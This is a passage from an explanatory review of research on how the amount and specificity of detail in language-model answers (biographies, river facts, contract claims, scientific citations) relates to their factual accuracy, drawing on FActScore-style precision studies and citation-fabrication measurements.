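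This resembles the indiscriminate speaker of the previous section, whose amount of detail is no guide to his accuracy, and not the bluffer, who gives more detail when he knows less. Every model made slightly more claims about the popular subjects in each category, so a reader who trusted the answers with fewer claims would, if anything, do slightly worse. The difference was somewhat larger in Chinese, where GPT-5 made 28 claims about a popular river and 22 about an obscure one, but the researchers consider their Chinese scores less reliable.

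A steady number of claims doesn't mean that the claims are equally specific. Braslavski and colleagues compared the river lengths in the models' answers with those in Wikidata, which allows a rough check. GPT-5 gave a length for 76 of the 81 popular rivers, or 94 per cent. Wikidata had lengths for at least 507 of the obscure rivers, because the researchers could compare that many of Qwen's answers. They could compare only 420 of GPT-5's, so GPT-5 gave a length for at most 83 per cent of the obscure rivers with a recorded length.

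GPT-5 therefore gave exact figures slightly more often for popular rivers, which it was more likely to have learned about, than for obscure ones. People show the same pattern more strongly. GPT-5's lengths were less accurate for obscure rivers, with a typical error (root mean square) of 99 km compared with 51 km for popular ones, even though obscure rivers are generally shorter.

Models may also pad their biographies to keep up the number of claims, and FActScore gives full credit for the padding. Amatya and colleagues found that 36 to 46 per cent of the biographies from models that wrote at length contained true claims that didn't address the request. Removing these claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points.

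Brevity can raise the score too. In the same study, the model with the highest precision for biographies usually wrote a single sentence, and its answers averaged only 0.4 supported claims. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that leaves out how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. *Beyond Precision* (2026) proposes adding a measure of recall that accounts for how important the missing facts are.

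If models pad their answers more when they know less, informative detail may fall while the number of claims stays the same. Braslavski and colleagues found that answers about obscure rivers and disasters used a less varied vocabulary, which fits with more padding but doesn't prove it. Their results show that the number of claims is a poor indicator of how well a model knows a subject, but they are less clear about specificity.

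### Lower precision later in the answer

All three original systems were less accurate later in a biography. This comparison keeps the person and the model the same, but the kind of information changes along the way. Biographies tend to open with facts such as nationality and profession, which Min and colleagues suggest appear more often in the training text. They also suggest that one mistake leads to more, although Zhao and colleagues later found this effect weak and short-lived.

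Earlier facts also tend to be vaguer. Many people are American judges, but only one became chief justice of a particular court in a particular year. Later claims may therefore be wrong more often because they are more specific, because they are less familiar to the model, or both. Min and colleagues did not measure specificity, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right. Their scoring may also make the decline look steeper than it is, since a true fact that depends on an earlier unsupported one still lowers the score for the later part of the text.

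## Asking one model for longer biographies

If the later parts of a biography are less accurate than the opening, asking for a longer biography should lower its precision. Comparing long and short answers that models happen to have written can't show whether it does, because a hard question could cause both a longer answer and a mistake. That could explain why a Mistral model's wrong answers tended to be longer than its right ones in *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of methods for detecting false answers. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by asking one model about the same subjects each time and changing only the length they requested.

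### Precision at different lengths

Zhao and colleagues asked an August 2024 version of GPT-4o for biographies of the 183 people in Min and colleagues' collection, at about 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words. They did the same with 140 subjects that aren't people, such as the Hendra virus and the Palace of Versailles. At every length, they asked for a comprehensive and detailed answer but also told the model to include only accurate information.

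The precision of the biographies fell from 94.5 per cent at 100 words to 92.2 per cent at 200 and 90.5 per cent at 500. For the other subjects it fell from 98.1 per cent at 100 words to 96.9 per cent at 500. These drops are small, but the share of unsupported claims rose by more than 60 per cent in both cases, from 5.5 to 9.5 per cent for the biographies and from 1.9 to 3.1 per cent for the other subjects.

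The fall in precision can't come from differences between models or in how famous the people are, because those stayed the same. So asking GPT-4o for more detail lowers its precision. Other models may behave differently, and Zhao and colleagues warn that their design may not suit models that are worse at following length instructions.

The measured fall in precision also depends on the automatic checker, BAFE, which makes some mistakes. Longer biographies probably contain more true facts that are hard to find online, and BAFE would wrongly reject some of these, so the real fall may be smaller.

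### How accurate the added claims are

A 500-word biography still contains the sort of basic facts that a 100-word one does, and these raise its average. The claims that the extra words bring must therefore be less accurate than the overall score. If the shorter answer has N₁ claims with precision p₁, and the longer one has N₂ claims with precision p₂, then:

precision of added claims = (N₂p₂ − N₁p₁) / (N₂ − N₁)

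If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, a 200-word biography has twice as many claims as a 100-word one, and a 500-word biography has five times as many.

- Second hundred words: (2 × 92.2 − 94.5) / 1 = 89.9 per cent
- Next three hundred words: (5 × 90.5 − 2 × 92.2) / 3 = 89.4 per cent

The claims added in a longer biography are less accurate than those in a short one, but about nine in ten are still true. At 20 claims per 100 words, a 100-word biography would contain about 19 true claims and 1 false one. Asking for 500 words instead would add about 72 true claims and 8 false ones. The longer version may suit a reader who plans to check the important claims, but not one who will copy them all.

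In these figures, accuracy drops after the first hundred words and then hardly changes, which looks more like an unusually accurate opening than a steady decline.

Longer biographies may contain more padding and so fewer claims per word, but the calculation doesn't depend much on claims growing exactly in proportion to length. If the 200-word biographies had only 1.8 times as many claims as the 100-word ones, and the 500-word biographies only 4 times as many, the results would be 89.3 and 89.1 per cent. The calculation also makes a more doubtful assumption, that a longer biography repeats the facts of the shorter one or at least gets them right equally often.

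### One judge at five lengths

Zhao and colleagues reproduce the five biographies GPT-4o wrote of Nisar Ahmad Kakru, a retired Indian judge. Kakru joined the High Court of Jammu and Kashmir in November 1997 and became Chief Justice of the High Court of Andhra Pradesh on 19 February 2010. The table shows each biography's account of these two events.

| Words requested | Became a judge in Jammu and Kashmir | Became Chief Justice in Andhra Pradesh |
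|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1997 | February 2010 |
| 200 | 1997 | 2009 |
| 300 | 1997 | 2009 |
| 400 | 7 March 1994 | 2009 |
| 500 | 7 July 2000 | 19 February 2010 |

The three shorter biographies give only the year of the first appointment, which is correct. The two longer ones give full dates that are more than six years apart, and both are wrong.

The second appointment shows the opposite. Three biographies give only a year, which is wrong, while the longest gives the correct exact date. GPT-4o evidently writes a new text each time instead of adding to the short biography, and it may get a fact wrong that it got right in fewer words. Some of the fall in precision may come from such changes to basic facts, in which case the added claims are somewhat more accurate than the calculation suggests.

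Much of the extra text about Kakru is vague. The 200-word version credits him with efforts to make his court more efficient, and the 400-word version adds that he worked to reduce the backlog of cases, which could be said of almost any chief justice. BAFE treats every statement as checkable, though Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some are too ambiguous to check. Their human annotators disagreed about vague praise, such as the claim that the actor Jonathan Haagensen had shown his appeal in the fashion industry. So some of the unsupported claims in longer biographies are probably vague, and exact names and dates may account for only part of the fall in precision.

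### Whether early errors cause later ones

If one error makes others more likely, errors will build up as an answer gets longer. Researchers call this error propagation.

Zhao and colleagues looked for it by marking each claim in a biography 1 if it was unsupported and 0 if it was supported. They then calculated the autocorrelation, which measures how well one mark predicts the mark k places later:

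r_k = Σ(x_t − x̄)(x_{t+k} − x̄) / Σ(x_t − x̄)²

Here x_t is the mark for claim number t, and x̄ is the average mark in that biography. A result of 0 means that errors k places apart are unrelated. The autocorrelation was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to 0 for claims further apart. For neighbouring claims, it was almost the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.18 with the small open model Llama 3.1 8B.

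Even a weak autocorrelation of 0.1 matters when errors are rare. If 9 per cent of claims are wrong overall, it implies that about 18 per cent are wrong just after an error, compared with 8 per cent just after a correct claim. Error propagation may not explain all of this difference, because neighbouring claims often come from the same sentence, and one wrong film title can make two of them false.

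Autocorrelation is also a poor test for a slow build-up of errors. If the error rate climbed steadily from 5 to 11 per cent over a biography, the coefficients would rise by less than 0.01. In a more informative second experiment, Zhao and colleagues had a language model insert a small error into the first sentence of each biography, for example by moving Harrison Ford's birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943. GPT-4o then continued from both the original sentence and the altered one.

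| Part of the biography | Precision, original opening | Precision, altered opening |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.08% | 82.95% |
| Second sentence | 92.01% | 91.50% |
| Everything after the first sentence | 90.79% | 91.17% |

The inserted errors barely affected the second sentence, and the text after the altered openings was slightly more accurate overall. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because it contained fewer claims, an average of 58.6 compared with 60.4. In one case, the altered sentence placed the radio presenter Mike Trivisonno in Cincinnati instead of Cleveland. GPT-4o still went on to describe his show on a Cleveland station, and it left out a birth date that it had got wrong in the original version.

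The inserted errors were deliberately minor, and a wrong birthday has little bearing on the rest of a biography. Confusing the subject with someone of the same name would probably lead to more errors.

Errors can also spread more easily in other kinds of text. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) tested models on tasks with a single correct answer. In one task, the model rewrites a DNA sequence by swapping A with T and C with G. The rule is simple, but the average precision was only 37.8 per cent. The researchers changed letters in a model's partial answer and had the model write the next letter again. Adding errors made the next letter more likely to be wrong. Correcting errors made it more likely to be right, but by a smaller amount.

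This task requires long, repetitive copying and no knowledge of the world, so it doesn't overturn the finding for biographies. But it means the finding may not extend to everything a model writes at length.

### Whether a long text is harder to continue accurately

As an answer grows, the model has more text to take into account at each step, which might lower accuracy even if the earlier text contains no errors. Zhao and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4o for biographies in two sections. The first section covered the person's early or personal life and varied in length. The researchers scored only the second, which was always about 200 words on the person's career.

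The length of the opening section made almost no difference to the precision of the career section. Precision was 92.50 per cent after 100 words on early life and 92.26 per cent after about 400. When the opening section covered personal life, precision rose slightly, from 92.49 per cent after about 150 words to 92.79 per cent after about 450. Longer opening sections presumably also contained more errors, so this is further evidence against propagation, at least from one topic to another.

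However, an effect that appeared early and then levelled off would not show up in this experiment, because the shortest opening section was already about 100 words long. Amit and colleagues found such an effect in the DNA task. Longer answers were less accurate even when the share of earlier errors was the same, but 95 per cent of the drop in accuracy came within the first 67 letters. It's unclear whether anything similar happens in biographies, but GPT-4o's precision did fall most sharply between the first and second hundred words.

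### Whether the model runs out of reliable facts

Zhao and colleagues favour a third explanation, fact exhaustion, which holds that a model first states what it knows best and turns to less reliable claims when asked for more. If so, 400 words on one part of a person's life should be less accurate than 400 words split between two parts, because the model uses up what it knows best sooner when it covers only one part.

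To test this, the researchers asked GPT-4o for 400 words on a person's early life and, separately, for 400 words on their career. They also asked for two biographies that gave 200 words to each topic, one starting with early life and the other with career. Both pairs therefore contained about 400 words on each topic, but the single-topic biographies needed 400 words of material on each, while the mixed ones covered the same 200 words' worth twice.

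| Topics | One topic, 400 words | Two topics, 200 words each | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early life and career | 86.02% | 88.27% | 2.25 points |
| Early life and personal life | 82.49% | 85.35% | 2.86 points |

Every pair of topics tested showed a difference of 2.25 to 2.86 points. All of the answers were about 400 words long, so length can't explain the difference. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to varying the depth of detail while keeping length constant.

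These figures also average the later claims with the earlier ones. If the first 200 words on early life and career are 88.27 per cent precise and the full 400 words are 86.02 per cent precise, the second 200 words must be about 83.8 per cent precise. The same calculation gives 79.6 per cent for early life and personal life. The later claims were therefore roughly 4 to 6 points less precise than the earlier ones, though about four in five were still true.

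Fact exhaustion is a hypothesis about a model's knowledge, which Zhao and colleagues could not observe directly. Tu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*, came somewhat closer by asking models about their own claims. They turned each claim from ChatGPT's biographies into a question and an answer, and asked ChatGPT whether the answer was right, first without and then with "none of the above" as an extra option. With this option, ChatGPT often stopped endorsing true claims, and did so more often for claims from later in a biography. Its knowledge of the later facts seems to have been less secure even when it had stated them correctly, as fact exhaustion predicts.

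The evidence from other models is less clear. Tu and colleagues found that GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B were also most accurate at the start of an answer, but their judgements of their own claims changed little from start to finish. Precision hardly fell for two Mistral models, but the number of unsupported claims still rose towards the end, which implies that the later parts contained more claims. Tu and colleagues attribute the general decline to weaker knowledge and error propagation.

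Errors that lead to more errors within the same topic could also explain part of the difference between the single-topic and two-topic biographies. For example, a model that has invented a school for someone may then invent a teacher there. The test with the career section would miss this because it measured only whether errors carried over from a different topic.

Topic also seems to affect precision more than depth does. A 200-word career section was about 92.5 per cent precise in the earlier experiment. If the early-life and career sections had about the same number of claims, the early-life sections must have been only about 84 per cent precise for the two to average 88.27 per cent. Precision was therefore about 8 points lower for early life than for career, while doubling the text on each topic lowered it by less than 3 points.

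The effect of depth is hard to isolate because a model that writes more about a topic also covers new parts of it. An account of someone's early life might start with their birthplace, then add their parents' jobs and their favourite subjects at school. These later claims may be no more specific than the birthplace, but fewer sources record them. Zhao and colleagues kept the headings the same but didn't control what the model wrote under them, so their results don't show whether precision fell because the claims became more specific or because the model turned to less familiar parts of the person's life.

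## Names, numbers and dates compared with other words

If exactness itself makes errors more likely, dates, numbers and names should be wrong more often than the other words in the same answers. *HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in biographies written by ChatGPT, but much of the difference comes from how it labelled and counted the words.

### Tracing false claims back to words

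Yeh and colleagues started from the ChatGPT biographies in Min and colleagues' collection, which human fact-checkers had marked claim by claim. ChatGPT had written biographies of 157 of the 183 people and declined to write the other 26. The researchers treated supported claims as true and all others as false, including the 8.3 per cent marked irrelevant.

They then divided each biography into units, each a single word or a phrase that belongs together, such as "strategic thinking", and labelled each unit true or false. One of their examples is the sentence "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", which makes a correct claim about a date and an incorrect one about a town. Both claims share the words "He was born", so each claim's label goes to the words that differ. "March 9, 1941" is labelled true and "Ramos Mejia" is labelled false. The shared words count as true, as do neutral words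 such as "on" and "in". When there is no similar claim to compare a claim with, its label goes to the most informative unit in the sentence, and the other units count as true.

GPT-4o labelled the dataset, guided by two examples that the researchers had labelled by hand. The researchers then reviewed and corrected the whole dataset, but changed few labels (a kappa of 0.94 between the versions before and after correction). The dataset contains 18,785 units, or about 120 per biography, with an average length of 1.63 words, and 15 per cent of the units are false.

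That seems low for a system with a FActScore of only 58.3 per cent. The two examples the researchers gave GPT-4o help to explain the difference. One is a two-sentence biography of the actress Marianne McAndrew that makes eight claims. Half of them are labelled false: her nationality, her being a singer, and her date and place of birth. But the text has 29 units, because "is", "an" and every comma and full stop also count, so only four of the 29, or 14 per cent, are false.

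### Error rates by kind of word

Yeh and colleagues used spaCy, a text-analysis program, to identify each word's part of speech, then counted how many words of each kind were in false units.

| Kind of word | Share of all words | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 4.4% | 36.2% |
| Common nouns | 17.5% | 33.6% |
| Proper nouns | 18.3% | 30.9% |
| Adjectives | 7.1% | 28.9% |
| Adpositions ("in", "of", "with") | 15.1% | 11.7% |

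The program also picked out named entities, which include organisations, places, titles of works and dates. Their error rates were often above 30 per cent, compared with 18.2 per cent for all other words. People's names were an exception, at 13.4 per cent.

These rates seem too high for an overall figure of 15 per cent. The false words of the five kinds in the table already make up 17 per cent of all words, before counting verbs, pronouns and the rest. The figures are compatible because the table counts words, while the 15 per cent counts units. Words outside named entities make up 73.8 per cent of the total. If about a third of the words in named entities are false, the rate for all words is:

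0.738 × 18.2 + 0.262 × 33 ≈ 22 per cent

The false 15 per cent of units therefore contain about 22 per cent of the words, so false units must average about 2.4 words and true ones about 1.5. This is plausible, since a full date or the name of a university takes several words and "is" takes one.

Counting words also gives longer items more weight. A wrong "March 9, 1941" adds two false numbers to the count, the day and the year, while a wrong "1941" adds one. If full dates are wrong more often than years alone, the rate of 36.2 per cent is higher than the share of numerical claims that are wrong.

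### How the labelling rules widen the gap

Neutral words count as true whatever the sentence claims, so their error rate could hardly have been high. The 11.7 per cent error rate for adpositions probably comes from longer units such as "his roles in soap operas", where "in" takes the label of the whole phrase. Yeh and colleagues also assume that pronouns are always correct, because in a biography they usually refer to the person in the request.

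The rule about the most informative unit probably widens the gap further. Suppose a model writes in a biography that an actor directed a film in which he only appeared. The mistake is in the word "directed", but under the rule, the film's title might well get the false label. The high agreement between GPT-4o and the researchers shows that they applied the rules consistently, but the rules could still lead them to mark the wrong word.

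A fairer comparison leaves out the words that are true by convention. The numbers, common nouns, proper nouns and adjectives in the table carry much of the content of a biography, and about 32 per cent of them are false. The error rate for numbers is only 4 percentage points above that average, and the rate for proper nouns is 1 point below it. Common nouns such as "actor" and "captain" have a higher error rate than proper nouns, although they are usually less specific. The comparison is imperfect because some common nouns belong to longer, more exact phrases, but it gives little reason to think that exact words are much more likely to be false than other informative words.

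The low error rate for people's names needs to be corrected upwards. Yeh and colleagues suggest that it is low because the request named the subject, so ChatGPT only had to repeat the name. If half of the words in people's names belonged to the subject, and ChatGPT always got those right, about 27 per cent of the others would be false. The repeated names also lower the rate for all proper nouns. If they made up one proper noun in six, the rate for the rest would be 37 per cent, about the same as for numbers. Both shares are guesses, but the true rate for names that ChatGPT had to supply itself is almost certainly higher than the published one. Exact words may therefore be wrong somewhat more often than adjectives and common nouns, but the difference is much smaller than the threefold gap between numbers and adpositions.

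### Errors towards the end of a sentence

Position within the sentence makes a larger difference. In each sentence, 9 per cent of the first six words were false, compared with 25 per cent of those in the middle and 36 per cent of the last six. This pattern within sentences is separate from the decline that Min and colleagues found over a whole biography.

English sentences tend to begin with something the reader already knows and to put new information last. One sentence in the collection, about the footballer Fernandinho's move from a Brazilian club to a Ukrainian one, starts with the six words "Fernandinho began his professional career with" and ends with the six words "Ukrainian club Shakhtar Donetsk in 2005". The opening has a name that came from the request and general words about a career, while the ending has a nationality, a club and a year, any of which could be wrong.

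The effect of position may therefore be largely an effect of word type. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare the same kind of word in different places, such as dates near the start of a sentence and dates near the end. Yeh and colleagues report results by position and by word type separately, so their figures can't settle the question. The labelling rules also affect the position result, since sentences in a biography often open with a pronoun, which always counts as true.

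Yeh and colleagues had other language models calculate how probable each word of the biographies was, given the text before it. The models gave the first few words of a sentence lower probabilities than later ones, where most of the errors were. One likely reason is that the earlier words in a sentence limit what can follow. After "Shakhtar", the word "Donetsk" is almost certain, whether or not the player ever joined the club.

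A low probability isn't a reliable sign of error either. One biography lists an actress's films after the words "appearing in films such as". The list could have started with any of several films she had made, so each title has a fairly low probability even though all of them are correct.

### False words and false claims

However reliable a model is, its factual errors can only be in words that carry checkable information, such as years and town names, and not in words like "the" or "of". Suppose two models each get 80 per cent of their claims right. One makes 10 claims per 100 words, of which 2 are false. The other makes 30, of which 6 are false. The denser text has three times as many errors per word, but a claim picked at random is equally likely to be false in either text.

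The *HalluEntity* figures are useful for deciding what to check. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes a detector aimed at items such as fabricated names. Yeh and colleagues tested five ways of detecting false units from word probabilities. The most successful, Focus, looks only at certain kinds of words, mostly those in named entities. At its best setting with one Llama model, it caught 66 per cent of the false units. Of the units it flagged, 38 per cent were false, compared with 15 per cent of all units.

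Some of that success comes from the labelling rules, which count "is" and "to" as true, so a method can ignore those words without lowering its score. Focus also flagged many correct names, including the title of a film that the actress had appeared in. Most of the units it flagged were true, so a reader who treated names and dates as suspect would reject a lot of accurate information.

None of this shows that sentences with more names and dates are less accurate per claim. Someone could test this directly by grouping the sentences in the biographies by how many names, numbers and dates they contain, then comparing the share of true claims in each group.

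### Error rates by kind of claim

Comparing whole claims avoids the problem of neutral words. *LegalHalluLens* (2026) reports error rates by type of claim for newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. However, the claims are about 510 contracts rather than facts recalled from memory.

| Kind of claim | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 70.3% wrong | 67.5% wrong |
| Obligations | 64.8% | 67.3% |
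| Other facts | 44.3% | 36.0% |
| Dates and times | 29.7% | 29.5% |

Both models were wrong about numbers more than twice as often as about dates and times, although a date can be just as exact as a number. Numbers and obligations had the highest error rates for every model tested.

Exactness does not seem to be the main cause of error. Dates had a lower error rate than numbers, and obligations had a higher one than dates, even though obligations often specify who must do what and under which conditions without giving a figure. *LegalHalluLens* attributes the high error rate for obligations to the many details that can go wrong, such as exceptions and limits on scope. A date in a contract is usually a single value that the model can copy word for word. A model answering from memory has no text to copy, so the low error rate for dates may not carry over to biographies.

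Real conversations give a rougher comparison. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) examined 800 answers that 25 language models had given to users, and found false or inconsistent content in 31.4 per cent of them. The rate was 60 per cent in conversations that opened with a question about dates, time and calendars, and also 60 per cent for mathematics and number problems. But these categories describe the topic of the question, not the kinds of claims within the answer. Finding how many days remain until a deadline, for example, takes a calculation, so an error there is weak evidence about the accuracy of dates in a biography.

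The way claims are checked may also explain part of the difference in accuracy between kinds of claims. *FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) used a program to match Wikidata statements to Wikipedia passages, and the program often missed passages that worded the fact differently. In one sample, it failed to find a match for 38 per cent of the statements about time, but for only 16 per cent of those about places. A fact-checking program with the same weakness would reject more true dates than true places, making a model equally accurate on both look worse at dates.

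## References to scientific papers

In a biography, detail and accuracy can change together, which makes it hard to tell how one relates to the other. References to scientific papers come closer to holding detail constant because they have a fixed set of fields: authors, title, year, journal or conference, volume, pages and often a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that links to the publication online. A model can fill in the same fields for a paper that doesn't exist, so the fabricated reference contains as much detail as a real one. A reader can usually tell them apart by searching for the title.

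*Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025) describes a detailed reference to an article that does not exist. Asked for papers on a marketing technique, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 suggested a 2010 article called "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with four authors, a volume, an issue and page numbers. The journal is real, the title starts like that of a genuine 2005 paper, and two of the surnames come from another study.

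Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had two early models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, write 84 short papers. In these papers, 55 per cent of GPT-3.5's references and 18 per cent of GPT-4's were to works that did not exist.

### Famous papers and obscure ones

Niimi tested whether GPT-4.1 gets references right more often when the paper is famous. Without web search, the model had to recommend five recent papers on each of twenty computing topics and give each paper's authors, year, title, journal, volume, issue and pages. It could leave a field blank if it was unsure, but the prompt allowed no explanations, which Niimi says effectively ruled out "I don't know" as an answer.

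Niimi then checked the 100 references by hand on Google Scholar. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2026), a longer account of the same experiment, reports that 15 references were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but contained at least one mistake, and 17 matched no known paper.

Niimi measured a paper's fame by its citation count, which, like page views in the studies of biographies and rivers, stands in for how often the subject appears in the training text. Each reference got 2 points if it was correct, 1 if it was partly correct and 0 if it was invented. Niimi then split the references at the median of 818 citations. The more cited half averaged 1.245 points and the less cited half 0.725. But an invented paper has no citations, so it presumably falls in the less cited half. If all 17 invented papers did, the real papers in that half averaged about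 1.09 points, which is much closer to 1.245.

A second analysis avoids this problem by using only references to real papers, 81 of them. A program turned the model's version of each reference, and the true one, into lists of numbers that represent the text. Niimi then calculated how closely the two lists matched:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, and a result of 1 means that the texts are practically the same. Similarity rose with the logarithm of the citation count (a correlation of 0.75), and the fitted line was:

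similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations)

Each tenfold increase in citations therefore adds about 0.20 to the score. The line gives 0.53 for a paper with 100 citations, 0.74 for one with 1,000 and 0.94 for one with 10,000. One reference with invented co-authors and the wrong venue, volume and pages still scored 0.798, so the score is not the share of fields that are right.

Many scores were close to 1 for papers with more than roughly 1,000 citations, and Niimi concludes that GPT-4.1 has memorised such papers almost word for word. The exact threshold in the longer account is 1,248, the citation count of the least cited paper in the near-perfect group. GPT-4.1 still made mistakes above that threshold, such as giving the wrong year, journal, volume and pages for a paper with 12,218 citations. Only 15 of the 100 references were completely correct, so at least two thirds of the references in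 the more cited half contained an error.

References to famous papers were still much more accurate, but the amount of detail in a reference did not show how famous the paper was. For a paper on image recognition with 75,567 citations, GPT-4.1 correctly gave all twelve authors, the year, the title and the conference. For "Self-Attention for Raw Numerical Tabular Data" it gave four authors, a year and a journal, but no such paper exists. Both references have the same kinds of detail, with no volume or page numbers, although the model recalled the first and confabulated the second. A reader could tell them apart only by already knowing how well known each paper is.

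A paper's fame can also cause mistakes. GPT-4.1 credited Ian Goodfellow and his colleagues, who wrote a famous 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, a method for generating images, with a review article they never wrote. Several well-known papers on this subject have similar titles, and Niimi suggests that the model blended them.

### Asking about narrower topics

If the model is most accurate on famous papers, requests on narrower topics should produce more fabricated citations. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, tested this with GPT-4o in June 2025. They asked for literature reviews on major depressive disorder (heavily studied), binge eating disorder (less studied) and body dysmorphic disorder (least studied). For each disorder, they requested one general overview and one specialised review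 of digital treatments, with at least 20 references in each.

The researchers searched several databases for each reference and called it fabricated if they found no publication that closely matched both its title and its authors.

| Disorder | Fabricated, general review | Fabricated, specialised review |
|---|---|---|
| Major depressive | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) |
| Binge eating | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
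| Body dysmorphic | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
| All three | 17 of 102 (17%) | 18 of 74 (24%) |

GPT-4o fabricated 6 per cent of its references on depression, 28 per cent on binge eating and 29 per cent on body dysmorphic disorder. Narrowing the topic had a less consistent effect than changing the disorder. The overall difference between general and specialised reviews could easily be due to chance. In the specialised reviews, the fabrication rate was lower for body dysmorphic disorder, and only the increase for binge eating was statistically significant.

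Even that result is fragile, because each cell of the table comes from a single review. The statistical test treats the 24 references in one review as independent, but a model that has invented one reference may go on to invent more, and a second attempt at the same review might have turned out quite differently. Linardon and colleagues conclude that specialised topics carry a greater risk, but their data support this much better for unfamiliar disorders than for narrow questions.

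GPT-4o supplied fewer references in the specialised reviews, and only 17 for digital treatment of body dysmorphic disorder, despite the request for at least 20. It seems to have adjusted the number of references somewhat to the size of the literature, whereas in the study of rivers and disasters the number of claims barely changed with how well known the subject was. However, the binge eating review shows that a short list of references could still be inaccurate.

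### Which fields models get wrong

A reference to a real paper can still contain false details, and studies differ on which field is least accurate. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) collected 108,000 references on 50 computing topics that nine freely downloadable models had written from memory. Author names were the least accurate field for every model. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with web search. They found that author names were among the most accurate fields, while the issue number was the least accurate, followed by the DOI. In GPT-4o's literature reviews, the DOI was the least accurate field.

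The table shows how often each field was correct. The figures from Chen and colleagues are for Qwen2.5 32B, the most accurate of their models overall, when they asked it for 15 references at a time.

| Field | Chen and colleagues: one model, from memory | Linardon and colleagues: GPT-4o, real papers only | Rao and Callison-Burch: three models with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 13% | 85% | 91% |
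| Title | 40% | 84% | 81% |
| Year | 41% | 77% | 88% |
| Journal or conference | 39% | 85% | 88% |
| Volume | – | 70% | 83% |
| Issue | – | 72% | 72% |
| Pages | – | 70% | 78% |
| DOI | 54% | 62% | 76% |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the task. Rao and Callison-Burch gave the models the paper's title and first author in the request, so the models could copy both. Chen and colleagues gave only a topic, and their percentages include references to papers that don't exist, in which almost every field is wrong. Linardon and colleagues excluded these references. They also accepted a reference as real only if its title and authors closely matched a publication, so these two fields were bound to look accurate.

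Scoring explains more of it. Rao and Callison-Burch counted an author list as correct if the first author's surname was right. When they required every surname to match, accuracy fell to about 80 per cent, and authors dropped from joint first to sixth among the nine fields they scored. An author list contains several claims, and one wrong name makes the whole list wrong. If a model had an 80 per cent chance of getting each of five names right, independently of the others, it would get the whole list right only 33 per cent of the time. In Niimi's data, GPT-4.1 often named the first author of moderately cited papers correctly, but it rarely got the co-authors right for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations.

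Qwen2.5 32B apparently got the DOI right more often than the title, which looks odd. Chen and colleagues' program looked up the DOI first where there was one, so a working DOI that belongs to another paper may have counted as a correct DOI with the wrong title and authors. If so, the DOI figure is too high and the other figures are too low.

The wording of a prompt can matter too. Niimi found almost no relation between a paper's citation count and whether GPT-4.1 gave the right year, and suggests that the model guesses the period when research on the topic was most active. A simpler possible explanation is that the prompt steered the model toward 2023, because it asked for recent papers and included a sample record with that date. All four faulty references that Niimi prints as examples are dated 2023, although the real papers appeared between 2020 and 2022.

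The number of references requested also affected accuracy, even though each reference had the same fields. Mistral Small 24B, also in Chen and colleagues' study, gave a correct title for 53 per cent of references when asked for five, but for 34 per cent when asked for fifteen. Across all the models, the first two references in a list were the most accurate. Accuracy dropped sharply at the third and then stayed at about that level. GPT-4o's biographies followed a similar pattern, with an unusually accurate opening and little further decline. Chen and colleagues likewise suggest that the models produce their most reliably memorised material first. Accuracy did not differ measurably between the eight reference styles tested, which included APA, Chicago and Vancouver.

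### Whether a DOI shows that a paper is real

A DOI is a very specific detail because it identifies a single publication. If models added DOIs mainly to references they could reproduce accurately, readers could treat a DOI as a sign that the reference is correct.

In the literature reviews, GPT-4o gave a DOI for 33 of the 35 fabricated references (94 per cent) and for about 96 per cent of the real ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.02, so the presence of a DOI was practically no help in telling real references from fabricated ones.

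More recent models have done slightly better. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) asked GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 for references on ten topics in neurological intensive care. They turned off web search and told the models not to fabricate anything. Of the 300 references, 85 were to papers that did not exist. The identifier, a DOI or an ID from the medical database PubMed, was missing from 54 per cent of the fabricated references and 26 per cent of the others.

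These figures give a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 in favour of a reference that has an identifier. The chance that the paper existed was 80 per cent with an identifier and 55 per cent without one. Detail was therefore a weak sign of truth here.

Part of the effect may come from differences between the models. DeepSeek-V3 fabricated only 8 references and gave an identifier for all of them. If it also gave one for each of its 92 other references, all the missing identifiers came from GPT-5.3 and Grok-4, which fabricated far more. For those two models, 60 per cent of the fabricated references and 46 per cent of their other references would then lack an identifier, and the ratio would shrink to about 1.35.

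Readers can learn much more about whether a reference is real by opening its DOI and checking that it leads to the cited article than by seeing that it has one. Of the 33 DOIs on GPT-4o's fabricated references, 12 were invalid and 21 led to unrelated articles, so a reader who checked only that the link opened would have accepted most of these references.

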